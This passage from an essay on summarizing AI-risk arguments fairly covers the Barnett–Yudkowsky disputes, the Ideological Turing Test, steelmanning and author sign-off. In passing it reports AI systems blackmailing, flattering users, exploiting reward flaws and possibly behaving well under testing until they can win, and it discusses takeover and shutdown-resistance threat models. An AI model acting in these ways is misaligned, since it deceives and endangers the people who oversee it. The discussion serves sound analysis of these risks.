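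Someone else in the thread suggested that GPT-4 makes human values easy to point at, because a program can ask it what is good, and Barnett accepted this as a fair summary of his view. Bensinger replied that a program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever picked up, and that nobody thinks this would help much with alignment. Others objected that a model inside the system would know far more about the decision than a stranger on the phone.

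Restoring the sources' wording weakens Barnett's objection but doesn't refute it. Soares wrote "safely extracting", and he explained to Barnett that his worry was about finding something that stays good when a very powerful system optimizes for it. Sensible answers to everyday moral questions are weaker evidence about that, for the same reason that a proxy can work well until it is optimized too hard. Barnett had anticipated this reply and thought it set a higher standard than the old essays had, since Yudkowsky had written in 2007 about capturing "all the judgments you would make", and those are an ordinary person's judgments.

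The discussion also shows why a critique should give the speaker and context of a quotation. Barnett noted that in 2010 Yudkowsky praised someone else's remark that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Barnett thought this somewhat supported the claim that Yudkowsky saw late language understanding as a major part of the alignment problem. But the person who wrote the remark was arguing that one ability would soon follow the other, so it is evidence about Yudkowsky's forecast, not about what makes alignment hard. That forecast seems to have been wrong. Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected such good language skills so early, and called this an update to some of their models.

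### Restating the target in numbered premises

Much of that argument could have been shorter if the old texts had numbered their premises. Philosophers often do this for an opponent. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, criticizes a paper by the philosopher Cappelen and colleagues, and begins by repeating the argument it examines:

1. AI systems will keep improving until they become extremely powerful.
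2. If they do, they will destroy humanity.
3. So AI systems will destroy humanity.

Svarc then reports that "destroy" can mean extinction, a drastic fall in the human population, or the loss of the ability to make meaningful choices, and that the period is the next few thousand years. Without these definitions, most readers would imagine extinction within their lifetimes and find the argument much less plausible.

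Cappelen and colleagues describe four ways the argument that AI will destroy humanity could fail, which they call survival stories. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people could ban the research. If neither happens, the systems might have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity, or people might be able to detect and disable the dangerous ones. Cappelen and colleagues claim to raise "significant challenges" to each story.

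Svarc defends only the third story, alignment, and says that this challenges premise 2 but not premise 1. A reader can therefore work out how much the defence would lower the risk. As an invented example, suppose each story has a 50% chance of coming true if the ones before it fail. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, a probability of 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If Svarc's defence raises the chance of alignment to 80%, the probability falls to 0.5³ × 0.2, or 2.5%. So a successful defence of one story can reduce the risk a lot without removing it.

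Cappelen and colleagues argue that people will build AI systems to promote some people's welfare over others', and that this will bring the systems into conflict with humans. Svarc replies that nation-states fit the same description, and nobody would conclude from this alone that they will destroy humanity. A critic would need to explain how the conflict leads to destruction.

Cappelen and colleagues also cite a spreadsheet of alignment failures from DeepMind as evidence against training on human feedback. Svarc points out that half the examples are older than the technique, then suggests a better use for them: failures across so many methods might make us expect the newer methods to fail too. Svarc presents this as a possible improvement, which makes clear that Cappelen and colleagues didn't make this argument themselves.

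The careful restatement also lets a reader catch an inconsistency in Svarc's critique. Cappelen and colleagues don't define a "significant challenge", so Svarc proposes asking whether the argument gives good reason to be much less confident in the alignment story. But Svarc later faults the paper for not showing that conflict would "necessarily" lead to destruction. That is a much stricter test, because an argument can justify considerable doubt without proving that anything must happen.

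### The book without numbered premises

In November 2025 Barnett returned to the subject in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, written with two co-founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They wanted to answer people who say their company will destroy the world, but found "no standard argument to respond to". They chose Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as the closest thing to one, and complained that the book relies on parables and never sets out its premises clearly.

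S.K., who answered them point by point on LessWrong, thought that a few phrases were enough to state the argument and went through it by chapter. With the help of that outline and the passages Barnett and colleagues quote, it can be set out as follows:

1. Humanity owes its power to intelligence, and machines could have more of it.
2. Developers can't see into an AI well enough to know why it does one thing rather than another.
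3. A machine can steer the world towards its goals without having anything like a human mind.
4. Training gives an AI goals that at best correlate with what its developers rewarded, and these are not the goals they intended.
5. The goals of a mature AI are practically impossible to predict, and people would not flourish if it achieved them, so it comes into conflict with us.
6. A superintelligence would win.
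7. Developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone. The methods must then work the first time on a system that could.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that everyone will die if anybody builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, and that countries must work together to prevent it. One of the three parts of their book is a story about an AI called Sable that shows how a machine might win. A critic who finds the story far-fetched hasn't refuted premise 6, since the machine could win in some other way.

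The first of Barnett and colleagues' three main objections is about evidence. They found "effectively zero empirical research" in the chapter that argues for misalignment, which includes about 800 words of conversation between two aliens and over 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company. An online appendix lists real cases, such as Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail and xAI's Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", as support for a theory of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that these behaviours are very human, and note that Hitler was a person.

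That is a good reply to the word "alien", which Yudkowsky and Soares chose. S.K. defends the word by pointing to GPT-4o's fixation on spirals, which few humans share. But the argument doesn't need the word. Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained", and a system that learned cruelty from people wouldn't be aligned either. As one forum reader observed, a single superintelligent human could be a disaster too. Barnett and colleagues have a better answer to this version of the argument. They say that cruel behaviour is rare in both chatbots and people, and that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour making humans more intelligent and should therefore accept an AI that is morally similar to us.

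The same objection covers the book's comparison between training and evolution. Nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would love ice cream, and Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI's eventual tastes are just as unpredictable. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution can adjust only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns in its lifetime, while training adjusts every connection in a network directly. They think training is more like upbringing, since a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. S.K. replies that people raised to disapprove of extramarital sex often have it anyway.

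The difference between genomes and networks does weaken the analogy, but premise 4 has other support. Barnett and colleagues provide some of it when they accept that today's systems flatter users and exploit flaws in their rewards, though they regard these as limited problems that developers can fix.

Barnett and colleagues' second objection is that the theory is unfalsifiable. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness tells us little about its goals, because its developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting that a colleague who brings in homemade cookies is trying to poison the office. They add that the theory would "most naturally predict" AI systems plotting to kill everyone, but that people rarely, if ever, catch them doing so.

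These complaints don't fit together well. If the theory predicts such plots and nobody finds any, it is falsifiable and in trouble. Barnett and colleagues could say that the authors reinterpret it after each failure, and they do accuse them of something like this. S.K. disputes the prediction itself, because no existing model could survive without people, so it would gain nothing by attacking them. By the book's own distinction between weak and powerful systems, the absence of such plots in 2025 is not a failed prediction. (Anyone who repeats the observation now should check what has happened since.)

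But even after the original wording is restored, the critics can still ask what the theory does predict about weak systems. One forum reader answered that many arguments about AI risk are logical rather than empirical. This is true of the step from premises to conclusion, but premises 4 and 5 are claims about what training does, and they need evidence. Barnett and colleagues didn't demand to see a hostile superintelligence first, and said that such a demand would be unreasonable.

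The third objection is to premise 7. Barnett and colleagues see no sharp line between AI that is too weak to resist us and AI that could kill everyone. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but can't conquer the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar stage, when developers can notice problems and correct them, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in their appendix by comparing AI to dragons that people try to enslave, which will roast their captors once they mature, however slowly they grow up.

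Premise 7 still holds if the transition is gradual, because there must still be a first system that could kill everyone. A gradual transition would give developers more practice before then, so the two sides disagree about whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. S.K. doubts that they do, because a system that knows developers are testing it may behave well until it can win. Barnett and colleagues think the record so far is encouraging, and they dismiss the comparison to dragons because nobody has ever raised one.

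The essay by Barnett and colleagues divided readers of the Effective Altruism Forum. One, who knew the book's argument only from podcasts, also wanted more evidence from its authors. Another wished that Barnett and colleagues had tried to strengthen the argument before refuting it. That would have been generous, but a critic who quotes a book at length and answers its claims has done enough. Even S.K. considers Yudkowsky's love of metaphor an "unfortunate quirk" that harms how people see his arguments. These readers already followed the debate, so their reactions are weak evidence of how the general public received the book.

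### Moving targets, caricatures and changed minds

Critics of AI risk arguments often say that the claims they attack keep changing. In *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a forum writer recalls finding it implausible, around 2018, that an AI would improve itself to superintelligence within days or months, before anyone had seen anything comparable. People now say they never predicted this, and that their model just didn't rule it out. The writer isn't sure whether that is true, but knows that relying on their own understanding of MIRI's texts would have led to bad predictions.

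The complaint is reasonable even if every author was honest. A reader who studies someone's work at length and ends up with the wrong forecast has found a fault in how that person communicates. Authors could help by saying which scenarios they expect and which are only illustrations. Yudkowsky and Soares both used stories about badly worded wishes for years, so it is not very surprising that people took wording to be the problem.

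An argument can also seem to shift when critics are in fact facing several different arguments. Barnett and colleagues are right that no single text represents everyone who fears an AI catastrophe, but when they wrote, Carlsmith's six numbered premises had been public for years. Refuting Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty doesn't refute Carlsmith's estimate of above 10%. Carlsmith's readers aren't being evasive when they point this out, unless they defended Yudkowsky and Soares's book until it came under attack and then said they had only ever meant 10%.

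Proponents complain that critics answer only caricatures of their arguments, and they have good examples. Bensinger found it "weirdly common" for people to think that MIRI's case depended on AI being bad at language, although MIRI's researchers had been denying this for 15 years. The complaint is weaker when a proponent uses it against every critic. Yudkowsky had heard the crude version of the criticism so often that he answered it when Barnett was making a more careful point, and participants then spent much of the discussion establishing what Barnett had said.

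Authors should also revise their arguments when new evidence arrives, and doing so isn't necessarily dodging. In the discussion with Barnett, Yudkowsky wrote that the success of deep learning was "a huge update against alignment success", because such systems are so opaque, and that the central role of language models might be a small update in favour. Evidence can point both ways, so he could reasonably stay pessimistic after the arrival of a technology he hadn't foreseen, though this may make some readers suspicious. He said which way each piece of evidence had moved him and why, so a critic can dispute his reasons.

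An author who revises an argument honestly states the old claim, the new one, and the evidence that led to the change. The author's confidence should usually change too. If an author gives up a premise the conclusion depended on but is still just as sure of the conclusion, a critic can fairly ask what now supports it.

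## Testing a summary before it is published

People who write summaries tend to fill the gaps in them from memory, so they need others to find some of the mistakes. Readers who share the original author's view can say whether the draft sounds like something they believe, and the author can say whether it matches the source. Writers working alone can also try to strengthen the argument, which sometimes exposes a premise they left out.

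### How the Ideological Turing Test works

In Alan Turing's original test, a judge converses with a human and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is which. In June 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a political version in *The Ideological Turing Test*, published on the website Econlib. Paul Krugman, a liberal economist, had claimed that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives can't do the reverse. Caplan, a libertarian, replied that people could measure this ability instead of boasting about it.

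Caplan suggested putting himself in a chat room with five liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour, then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman would, but Krugman didn't take up the offer. Caplan also wanted the test to compare people in the same field, since an economist who can't explain a philosopher's views may just not know much philosophy.

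Someone who wants to test a summary can run a written version:

1. Ask several people who hold the view to answer a question about it in about 150 words, such as "Why might advanced AI systems seek power?"
2. Have the summarizer answer the same question at the same length, as if he held the view.
3. Remove names and life stories.
4. Show the statements in random order to other people who hold the view and don't know who wrote what.
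5. Ask the judges how likely each statement is to be genuine, and which sentence made them doubt it.

The sentences that judges doubt are more useful than the score for fixing a draft. If three judges object to the same clause, the summarizer has probably added something that people who hold the view don't believe.

It matters whether the judges know the writer's own views. In *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), a libertarian blogger who had tried to imitate liberal arguments reported that more readers thought he had failed than succeeded. But those readers knew from the start that he was a libertarian, so they were looking for mistakes.

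### What happened in the trials

Researchers had tried something similar long before Caplan named it. Econlib quotes an account of a 1972 study by Dawes and colleagues, in which hawks and doves wrote statements of their own side's views and the other side's, then judged the statements about their own side. Hawks rejected 16 of 40 statements by doves as too extreme, and 11 of 40 by other hawks. Doves rejected 9 of 40 statements by hawks and 8 of 40 by other doves. Without the hawks' own statements for comparison, it would look as if doves had misrepresented hawks 40% of the time.

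*Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* reports a much larger trial, using data from 2019. The researchers randomly assigned 902 American partisans to write at least 100 words explaining why they were a Democrat or why they were a Republican, so about half had to pretend. Another 746 people each read 16 statements and guessed which were real. Writers could earn a bonus for convincing a majority of readers, and readers could earn one for guessing correctly.

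The readers did no better than chance, even with statements from their own party, and their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. Strong partisans were as good at pretending as moderates, and writers couldn't predict how convincing their own statements would be. So a summarizer's confidence that they could pass for the other side is weak evidence that they could.

Both parties passed, but the readers deserve some of the credit. They called too many statements real, and a statistical model sorted real from fake correctly about 70% of the time. The fakes therefore did differ from the real statements in ways that readers failed to notice. (A chatbot was no substitute for a panel. In May 2024 the researchers tried ChatGPT as a judge, and it was even more trusting than the humans. Newer models may do better.)

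In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) recruited people in Britain on opposite sides of Brexit, Covid-19 vaccines and veganism, and asked each to give three reasons that someone on either side might offer. People who held the view then rated how far they agreed with each reason, rather than guessing whether its writer was sincere. A writer passed if these raters agreed with the imitation at least as much as with reasons from their own side. The researchers found high mutual understanding on all three topics. Those who passed were also less likely to consider their opponents ignorant, immoral or irrational, though this doesn't show which came first.

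This design suits summaries better because "Do you agree with this?" is closer to what a summarizer needs to know than "Is this writer lying?" But people readily agree with bland statements. Almost anyone who worries about AI would agree that "AI could be dangerous if we aren't careful," even though that sentence leaves out the whole argument.

The results may also be too optimistic a guide to alignment. The American researchers suggest that their writers did well because everyone constantly hears about Democrats and Republicans. Few people hear the reasoning behind instrumental convergence that often. The researchers also mention a study by Mike Yeomans in which people were bad at pretending to support or oppose Obamacare, so success isn't guaranteed even on a famous topic.

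### Cues that mislead the judges

Judges often rely on details unrelated to understanding. The blogger Leah Libresco ran tests in which atheists and Christians imitated each other. In *Imitation is the Sincerest Form of Argument*, she describes how one Catholic won while posing as an atheist. Many atheist judges had assumed that no Christian would enjoy a certain webcomic. Another reader was sure that an entry was Christian because its writer mentioned having been to seminary. He was right, but he would have reached the same conclusion if the entry had misrepresented Christianity throughout.

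Caplan was a judge and reports in *Judge the Religious Turing Test* that he wasn't more than 80% certain about any answer. He treated references to obscure atheist authors as a sign of a real atheist, and long discussion of the problem of evil as a sign of a fake one. He had earlier told Econlib (2011) readers that questions about current events, which he didn't follow, would expose him, as would questions that required him to imitate a political mood. Neither kind of question would test whether he understood a liberal argument.

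Readers can also mistake sincere entries for fakes. In a test about social justice, the runner-up's imitation of the other side convinced 75% of readers. But *Intellectual Turing Test Results* reports that, among entries by genuine supporters, the runner-up's honest entry tied for the most likely to be judged fake, perhaps because it was too short. In Libresco's test, a liberal Christian did badly with a sincere answer because judges associated liberalism with atheism.

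The choice of questions also affects the result. Libresco thought her first set was too easy to answer from stereotypes, so she wrote stranger ones for the second year. The answers became more varied, and some atheists accused one another of being fakes. For alignment, "Are you worried about AI?" would be an easy question, but "What would you say to someone who proposes to switch the system off?" requires the writer to know the argument.

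Organizers also have trouble keeping their judges. In *Returning to Turing Test Methodology* (2012), Libresco reports that far fewer people judged the later entries, because they got tired. She counted only atheists when scoring the atheist round and only Christians when scoring the Christian one, which left her with even fewer judges. A volunteer will probably read only four or five short statements carefully.

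### Why a small panel passes poor imitations

Suppose 20 judges each read one genuine statement and one imitation, and say which is genuine. If they are only guessing, 15 or more will be right about 2% of the time. An organizer could therefore decide that the imitation fails if at least 15 judges spot it.

That rule rarely fails a good imitation, but it passes many bad ones. If an imitation is poor enough that each judge has a 65% chance of spotting it, 15 or more of the 20 will spot it only about a quarter of the time, so the summarizer will pass about three-quarters of the time.

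Even an exact tie is weak evidence. If 10 of the 20 judges are right, such judges could plausibly spot the imitation anywhere from about 27% to 73% of the time. With 100 judges, the organizer could set the bar at 61 correct answers, which judges who were only guessing would reach about as rarely as 15 out of 20. If each judge had a 65% chance of being right, the group would reach that bar about 83% of the time.

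These figures assume that the judges make their mistakes independently, which is often false. A hundred atheists who all wrongly believe that Christians dislike a particular webcomic will make the same mistake. Several pairs of statements by different writers are therefore better than one pair with a bigger panel.

A very low score is also informative. If only 5 of the 20 judges are right, they probably noticed a difference but mistook the imitation for the real believer's writing, since guessing would also produce a score that low only about 2% of the time. The summarizer may have written what people expect a believer to say, which differs from what the real believer thinks.

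### What a pass doesn't show

People who hold a view can share a summary's distortion of it. For example, people who learned about instrumental convergence from a reference page that applies it to all advanced AI systems would probably accept "all" in a summary. They would also miss a wrong date or a dropped "by 2070" unless they remembered the source.

A faithful summary can also fail the test. Carlsmith gave two of his six premises a probability of only 40%, and a panel of people who are nearly certain of catastrophe might doubt that anyone on their side would write that. So an Ideological Turing Test is a good way to check what people who fear an AI takeover believe, but a poor way to check what Carlsmith argued in 2021. That requires comparing the summary with his text, and perhaps asking him.

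### The argument over steelmanning

Rob Bensinger, who defended MIRI against Barnett, thinks that people in an argument should normally try to pass each other's Ideological Turing Tests. By this he means describing someone's beliefs and reasoning correctly, not copying their jargon. Some people recommend steelmanning as the fair way to treat an opponent, but in *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche*, he describes it as a skill that is occasionally useful.

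Bensinger's main reason is that what a person believes is a question of fact. Someone who replaces a person's bad argument with a better one is no longer describing what that person believes, often without noticing, and will find it harder to understand what the person does next. He objects even more to "charity", because people use the word both for being friendly and for having accurate beliefs about others, even though a writer can be friendly to an author and still misunderstand her.

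He quotes two people whose arguments have been steelmanned. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote that steelmanned versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views". Yudkowsky accepts one kind of steelman in conversation, where a speaker says what would seem most plausible on the speaker's own assumptions, which makes those assumptions visible. A speaker can also accept a conclusion for a different reason and ask whether that is enough to move on. Yudkowsky warns that it may not be, because the exact argument can matter later.

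A summary of an alignment argument can keep the conclusion but change the reasoning. A summarizer who finds the argument about misaligned goals weak might try to improve it by arguing instead that criminals could misuse powerful AI. Both versions conclude that AI is dangerous, but a reader of the second might think that keeping the systems away from criminals would solve the problem. That would not stop a system from pursuing the wrong goal while its owner is using it.

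A reply on LessWrong reverses Bensinger's title, arguing that steelmanning is normal and passing the test is niche. Its author usually wants to know about the world, not about other people's beliefs about it. He couldn't pass for a believer in extrasensory perception, and he thinks this is basically fine, because he has good reasons to reject the idea and not enough time to learn every argument for it. He also doesn't want critics to have to pass a test before they criticize him, since that would make it harder for them to point out his mistakes.

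He compares steelmanning to programming. When a colleague suggests a change to his code, he often accepts it with changes of his own, and nobody feels misrepresented. Similarly, if a critic's objection has a flaw he can fix, he learns more from answering the repaired objection than from pointing out the flaw. When people keep attacking a strawman, he recommends asking them to restate the view in their own words, but he thinks needing to do this is a sign that the conversation has gone wrong.

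A commenter asked how anyone can steelman an idea without first understanding it. The person who replied conceded that someone who doesn't understand it at all shouldn't try. But he thinks understanding comes in degrees, and that a reader can follow a text well enough to improve it even if they couldn't have written it. This seems right for small repairs. Improving an unfamiliar argument is riskier, because a step that looks like a mistake may depend on something the author thought too obvious to write down.

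On the Effective Altruism Forum, *In favor of steelmanning* defends the practice as a way to learn from people who start from different assumptions. The writer imagines that he is sad and a friend says he should get a dog. If he tries to pass the friend's test, he will focus on how joyful dogs are, which the friend stressed, and remain unconvinced. If he looks for the part that seems strongest to him, he may notice the friend's remark that a dog makes the house feel less empty, and get a cat.

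Getting a cat is a good decision, but "a cat" is a terrible summary of what the friend recommended. The post largely accepts this. It compares a steelman to fan fiction about someone's idea and advises people to say when they are offering one. It suggests aiming for something closer to the Ideological Turing Test during a conversation and steelmanning freely afterwards. *Dangers of steelmanning / principle of charity* is stricter about attribution. It says the improved argument belongs to the person who improved it, who shouldn't attribute it to anyone else "even rhetorically".

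A commenter on the forum post reasonably asked why you would spend time building a stronger version of an argument when you could look one up. In alignment, somebody has usually written one. A critic who finds a weak argument for AI risk in a newspaper will generally learn more from an hour reading Carlsmith's report than from an hour trying to invent a better argument.

Steelmanning can also be condescending or go too far. Benny Smith has heard people announce a steelman in a way that implies believers are too stupid or crazy to defend themselves. He prefers to describe steelmanning as answering the version of an argument you "agree with the most", since nobody is a perfect judge of which version is strongest. *Strawmen, steelmen, and mithrilmen* uses "mithrilman", after Tolkien's super-strong metal, for an argument that people treat as much stronger than it is and accept without understanding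 the reasons for it.

Specifying the task resolves much of this dispute. A writer reporting a view should use the Ideological Turing Test as the standard, because improving the argument makes the report inaccurate. To test whether the view is true, the writer should steelman it, because little can be learned from refuting a weak version. A critic usually does both and should keep them in separate paragraphs.

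Steelmanning has one use for a summarizer. If they think of an obvious repair to the argument while drafting, they should first look for it in the source. Someone summarizing the paperclip story may wonder why nobody switches the machine off, and think of adding that it would resist. Bostrom had already written that it would. If the source doesn't contain the repair, the flaw is in the original argument and the summary should leave it visible.

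### Rapoport's rules

The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommends rules for critics that he credits to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. The first, which Brand and colleagues quote, is to restate a position so clearly and fairly that its holder says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way". The critic must then list any points of agreement and say what she has learned from the other person before she objects.

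The rules work well for a critique. A critic who has to list points of agreement will often discover which premise she rejects, and readers can see that she understands it. But the first rule sets the wrong target for a summary, because it asks for a restatement that the author wishes she had written. Such a restatement improves on her text and may be a steelman. A summary is more useful to readers if the author would respond, "Yes, that's what I said."

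### Asking the author

Author sign-off means asking a source's author whether a summary is accurate before publishing it. This takes little effort when the author can be reached, and it can catch errors that no panel would, such as the omission of a condition the author considers essential but mentioned only once. Carlsmith gave feedback on one of the forum summaries of his report, and LeCun corrected a detail in the summary that Bengio posted during their Facebook debate.

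Authors are busy, so a narrow question is more likely to get an answer than "What do you think?" A message to the invented researcher from the start might read:

> I'm summarizing the March version of your paper for a newsletter, and the paragraph is below. Have I made any claim stronger than you did, or left out a condition that would change what a reader concludes? If you have changed your mind since March, please tell me separately. I plan to publish on Friday.

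The question about changed minds has to be separate because an author may correct a summary of an old text to match what she thinks now. If someone had sent Carlsmith a summary of his 2021 report in the summer of 2022, he might reasonably have asked them to replace 5% with "above 10%". The summary would then have matched his current view but misstated the report's estimate. Authors can also misremember what they meant, so Yudkowsky's approval of a summary today would be weak evidence about what he meant by the paperclip maximizer in 2003.

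Some authors will also prefer a version that makes them look better. Etzioni seemed to retreat to a safer claim when challenged, so a summarizer who asked him to approve a description of his article might have ended up with only that claim. A summarizer can guard against this by checking the author's reply against the text. An author who says "I never wrote that" should be able to point to the passage that shows it. If she asks for a condition that the source doesn't contain, the summary can report it as a later clarification.

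One author can't approve a summary on behalf of co-authors. Mitchell, for example, put her objection to the pause letter differently from the statement she had signed with her co-authors. A summarizer who hears from one of the intelligence-explosion paper's 22 authors should thank that person by name and not write that "the authors" confirmed anything.

Many newsrooms restrict or forbid sign-off. A politician or company that sees a story early can press for softer wording, withdraw an awkward quotation, call a lawyer or give the news to a friendlier outlet. Readers may also suspect that the subject of the story controlled it. These are good reasons not to show criticism to its target before publication, but they apply less to a paragraph that only explains what a paper argues. A reporter who can't send that paragraph may still be able to read out a quotation or ask by phone, "Is it right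 that the tenfold speed-up starts only after full automation?" That question would have prevented Exame's error about the date.

The writer should keep the final decision and describe the check accurately. The article can say "Lee checked this paragraph for accuracy" if she did, but "Approved by Lee" suggests that she endorses the whole article. If she didn't reply, the writer shouldn't mention her.

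### Writing with an opponent

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together on a text or study that both sides accept. The joint article on *AI 2027* and normal technology is an example. This protects against flattery better than ordinary sign-off, because each side has a reason to object when the other's position sounds too good.

Asking opposing camps to agree on a summary adds a lot of time, and it depends on finding opponents who are willing to be precise. The two camps can also agree on a sentence because it is vague. To check for this before publishing, each side could write down what evidence would make the sentence false. If their answers differ, they are interpreting the sentence differently.

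### Choosing a check

The right check depends on how many people will rely on the summary without seeing the source, and on how hard an error would be to correct. A forum comment needs less checking than a briefing for ministers, even if both are 50 words long. The times below are rough guesses and don't include waiting for replies.

| Kind of summary | Check | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A post or comment about one text | Compare it with the source, then ask someone who hasn't read the source what they now believe | Minutes |
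| A headline or slogan | Ask a few newcomers to reconstruct the argument from it | An hour or two |
| A news story or newsletter item about one text | Ask the author about the explanatory paragraph, or about its riskiest claim if the newsroom forbids more | Under an hour |
| A description of what a whole camp believes | Show it to three to five members of that camp and ask which sentence they would reject | A few hours |
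| A critique of a named author | Ask the author to check the restatement but not the criticism, and label any steelman as your own | A few hours |
| A textbook chapter, reference page or government briefing | Ask the author and an informed critic, and run a blind test with several statements if the text describes a camp | Days to weeks |
| A text that both sides of a dispute will cite | Write it with an opponent | Weeks to months |

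Three to five people are far too few to certify a description, as the figures for 20 judges show. It is still worth asking them, because if even one member of the camp says "none of us thinks that" and can explain why, the writer has something to check.

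## Writing caveats that survive and correcting those that were lost

Authors can't check every summary of their work, so they benefit from writing conditions that are hard to drop. The best evidence on how to do this comes from health news, where researchers can compare a study with its press release and the news stories that followed.

### Whether careful wording reaches the news

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press*, examined 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the journal articles behind them and 668 news stories. They looked for advice, causal claims and conclusions about humans in the releases and stories that went further than the journal articles.

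| Exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories, if the release contained it | News stories, if it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims from correlations | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans from animal or cell studies | 36% | 86% | 10% |

About seven in ten news stories that overstated a causal claim followed a press release that had already overstated it. Scientists usually approve these releases, so Sumner and colleagues hold the scientists responsible for most of the exaggeration. The study can't prove that journalists copied the exaggeration from the releases, because anyone writing about some research articles may be tempted to exaggerate them in the same way.

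Exaggerated releases didn't clearly get more coverage. Newspapers picked up 57% of the releases with exaggerated causal claims and 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Releases with a caveat about causation were covered slightly more often than those without, but there were few of them, and press officers may have felt free to add a caveat only when they already expected interest.

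In *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) tested careful wording in a randomized trial. Nine British press offices sent them 312 releases before publication, and the researchers randomly assigned each release to one of four groups. For one group, they suggested a headline and main claims that matched the evidence, with words such as "may" for observational studies and direct causal language for experiments. For another, they suggested a sentence about whether the study could show cause and effect. A third group received both suggestions, and the control group received only an irrelevant synonym change. Press offices could reject any suggestion. The researchers then coded 2,257 news stories without knowing which group each came from.

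| In the news stories | Suggestion made | No suggestion | Final release was careful | Final release was not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline matched the evidence | 56% | 52% | 60% | 32% |
| Main claim matched the evidence | 62% | 60% | 67% | 39% |
| Explicit statement about causation | 15% | 10% | 20% | Under 1% |

Only the first two columns compare randomized groups, and the only statistically significant difference between those groups is in headlines. The groups barely differed because many press offices had already started writing carefully. Among observational studies, 82% of main claims matched the evidence even where the researchers had suggested no change. The last two columns show what happened after journalists received a careful or careless release. Those gaps are much larger, but other differences between the releases could explain part of them.

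Most of the improvement in headlines came from the group that received both suggestions, where 62% of headlines matched the evidence, compared with 49% to 52% in the other three groups. The trial wasn't designed to compare the groups this way, so the difference is only a hint that careful claims and explicit caveats work better together.

The trial found no sign that caution reduced news coverage. About 55% of releases made the news whether or not the researchers had suggested more careful claims. But the margin of error includes a fall to about 46%, so an author shouldn't promise a press officer that caution won't reduce coverage.

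Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, report that causal overstatement in press releases fell after the 2014 study, though the timing alone doesn't show that the study caused the decline.

### What an author can do

An author should put the most important condition inside the main sentence, because a journalist who copies the sentence will usually copy the "may" inside it. When a press release about an observational study made a cautious main claim, 64% of the news stories did too, but only 20% of stories repeated an explicit caveat. This comparison overstates the benefit of cautious wording a little, since 34% of stories were cautious even when the release wasn't.

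A caveat is safer in some parts of a sentence than in others. The invented researcher began her sentence with "Unless developers find a better way to check those answers", which an editor can delete without damaging the grammar. She could have written, "Rewarding answers that nobody can check could teach some systems to give answers that only look right." If an editor cuts "that nobody can check", the rest sounds odd enough that someone may notice.

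Journalists and podcast hosts need a short version and will write their own if the author doesn't provide one. The author should write one of about 50 words and another of about 15, and put them where people copy from, such as the abstract or the top of the web page. Official short versions also need checking, since GovAI's version of the intelligence-explosion paper left out the threshold that AI systems had not yet reached.

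It also helps to say what the text doesn't claim. Yudkowsky did this only after his TIME article had appeared. But readers will skip a long list of denials, so the author should ask a few newcomers what they took the text to mean and deny only their misreadings. Denials don't always prevent misreading. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their essay that "normal" didn't mean unimportant, but they still had to publish a guide to misreadings.

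Forecasts need to include the date they were made and explain what their numbers mean. "In April 2025 I thought there was a 50% chance of this by the end of 2028" is clumsier than "2028", but someone reading it two years later can tell when the forecast was made and what the year meant.

### The objection to hedging

Some authors will object that heavy hedging makes a text unreadable or unfalsifiable. A page on which every verb is "may" or "might" is unpleasant to read, and the press-release trial doesn't show otherwise. It tested one or two careful statements in a short text, and it measured news coverage, not whether people read to the end. However, Adams and colleagues mention parallel research in which caveats made scientists seem less confident without making readers less interested.

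But they suggested cautious claims only for weak evidence, and direct claims for strong evidence. An author can do the same, and often replace several vague hedges with one exact condition. "Some systems could, if nobody can check their answers" is more informative than "it is possible that under certain circumstances problems may perhaps arise".

The worry about falsifiability is justified for a statement such as "AI could be dangerous", which no outcome would contradict. Probabilities, however, can be tested over many predictions. One event can't refute a 70% forecast, but if someone gives 70% to each of 20 unrelated predictions and only six come true, she was far too confident.

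Uncertain authors can also make predictions specific enough to be proved wrong. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with what had happened and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later added a dated note that the figure was more like 75%. They had never been sure that 2027 was the right year, but they could still tell that the scenario had been too fast.

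### METR's time horizon

Careful wording won't prevent every misreading, so authors also have to correct some. METR tests AI systems on tasks, mostly in software and research, and compares the results with how long skilled people take. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it should have about a 50% chance of completing. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's at "around 4 hrs 49 mins", with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

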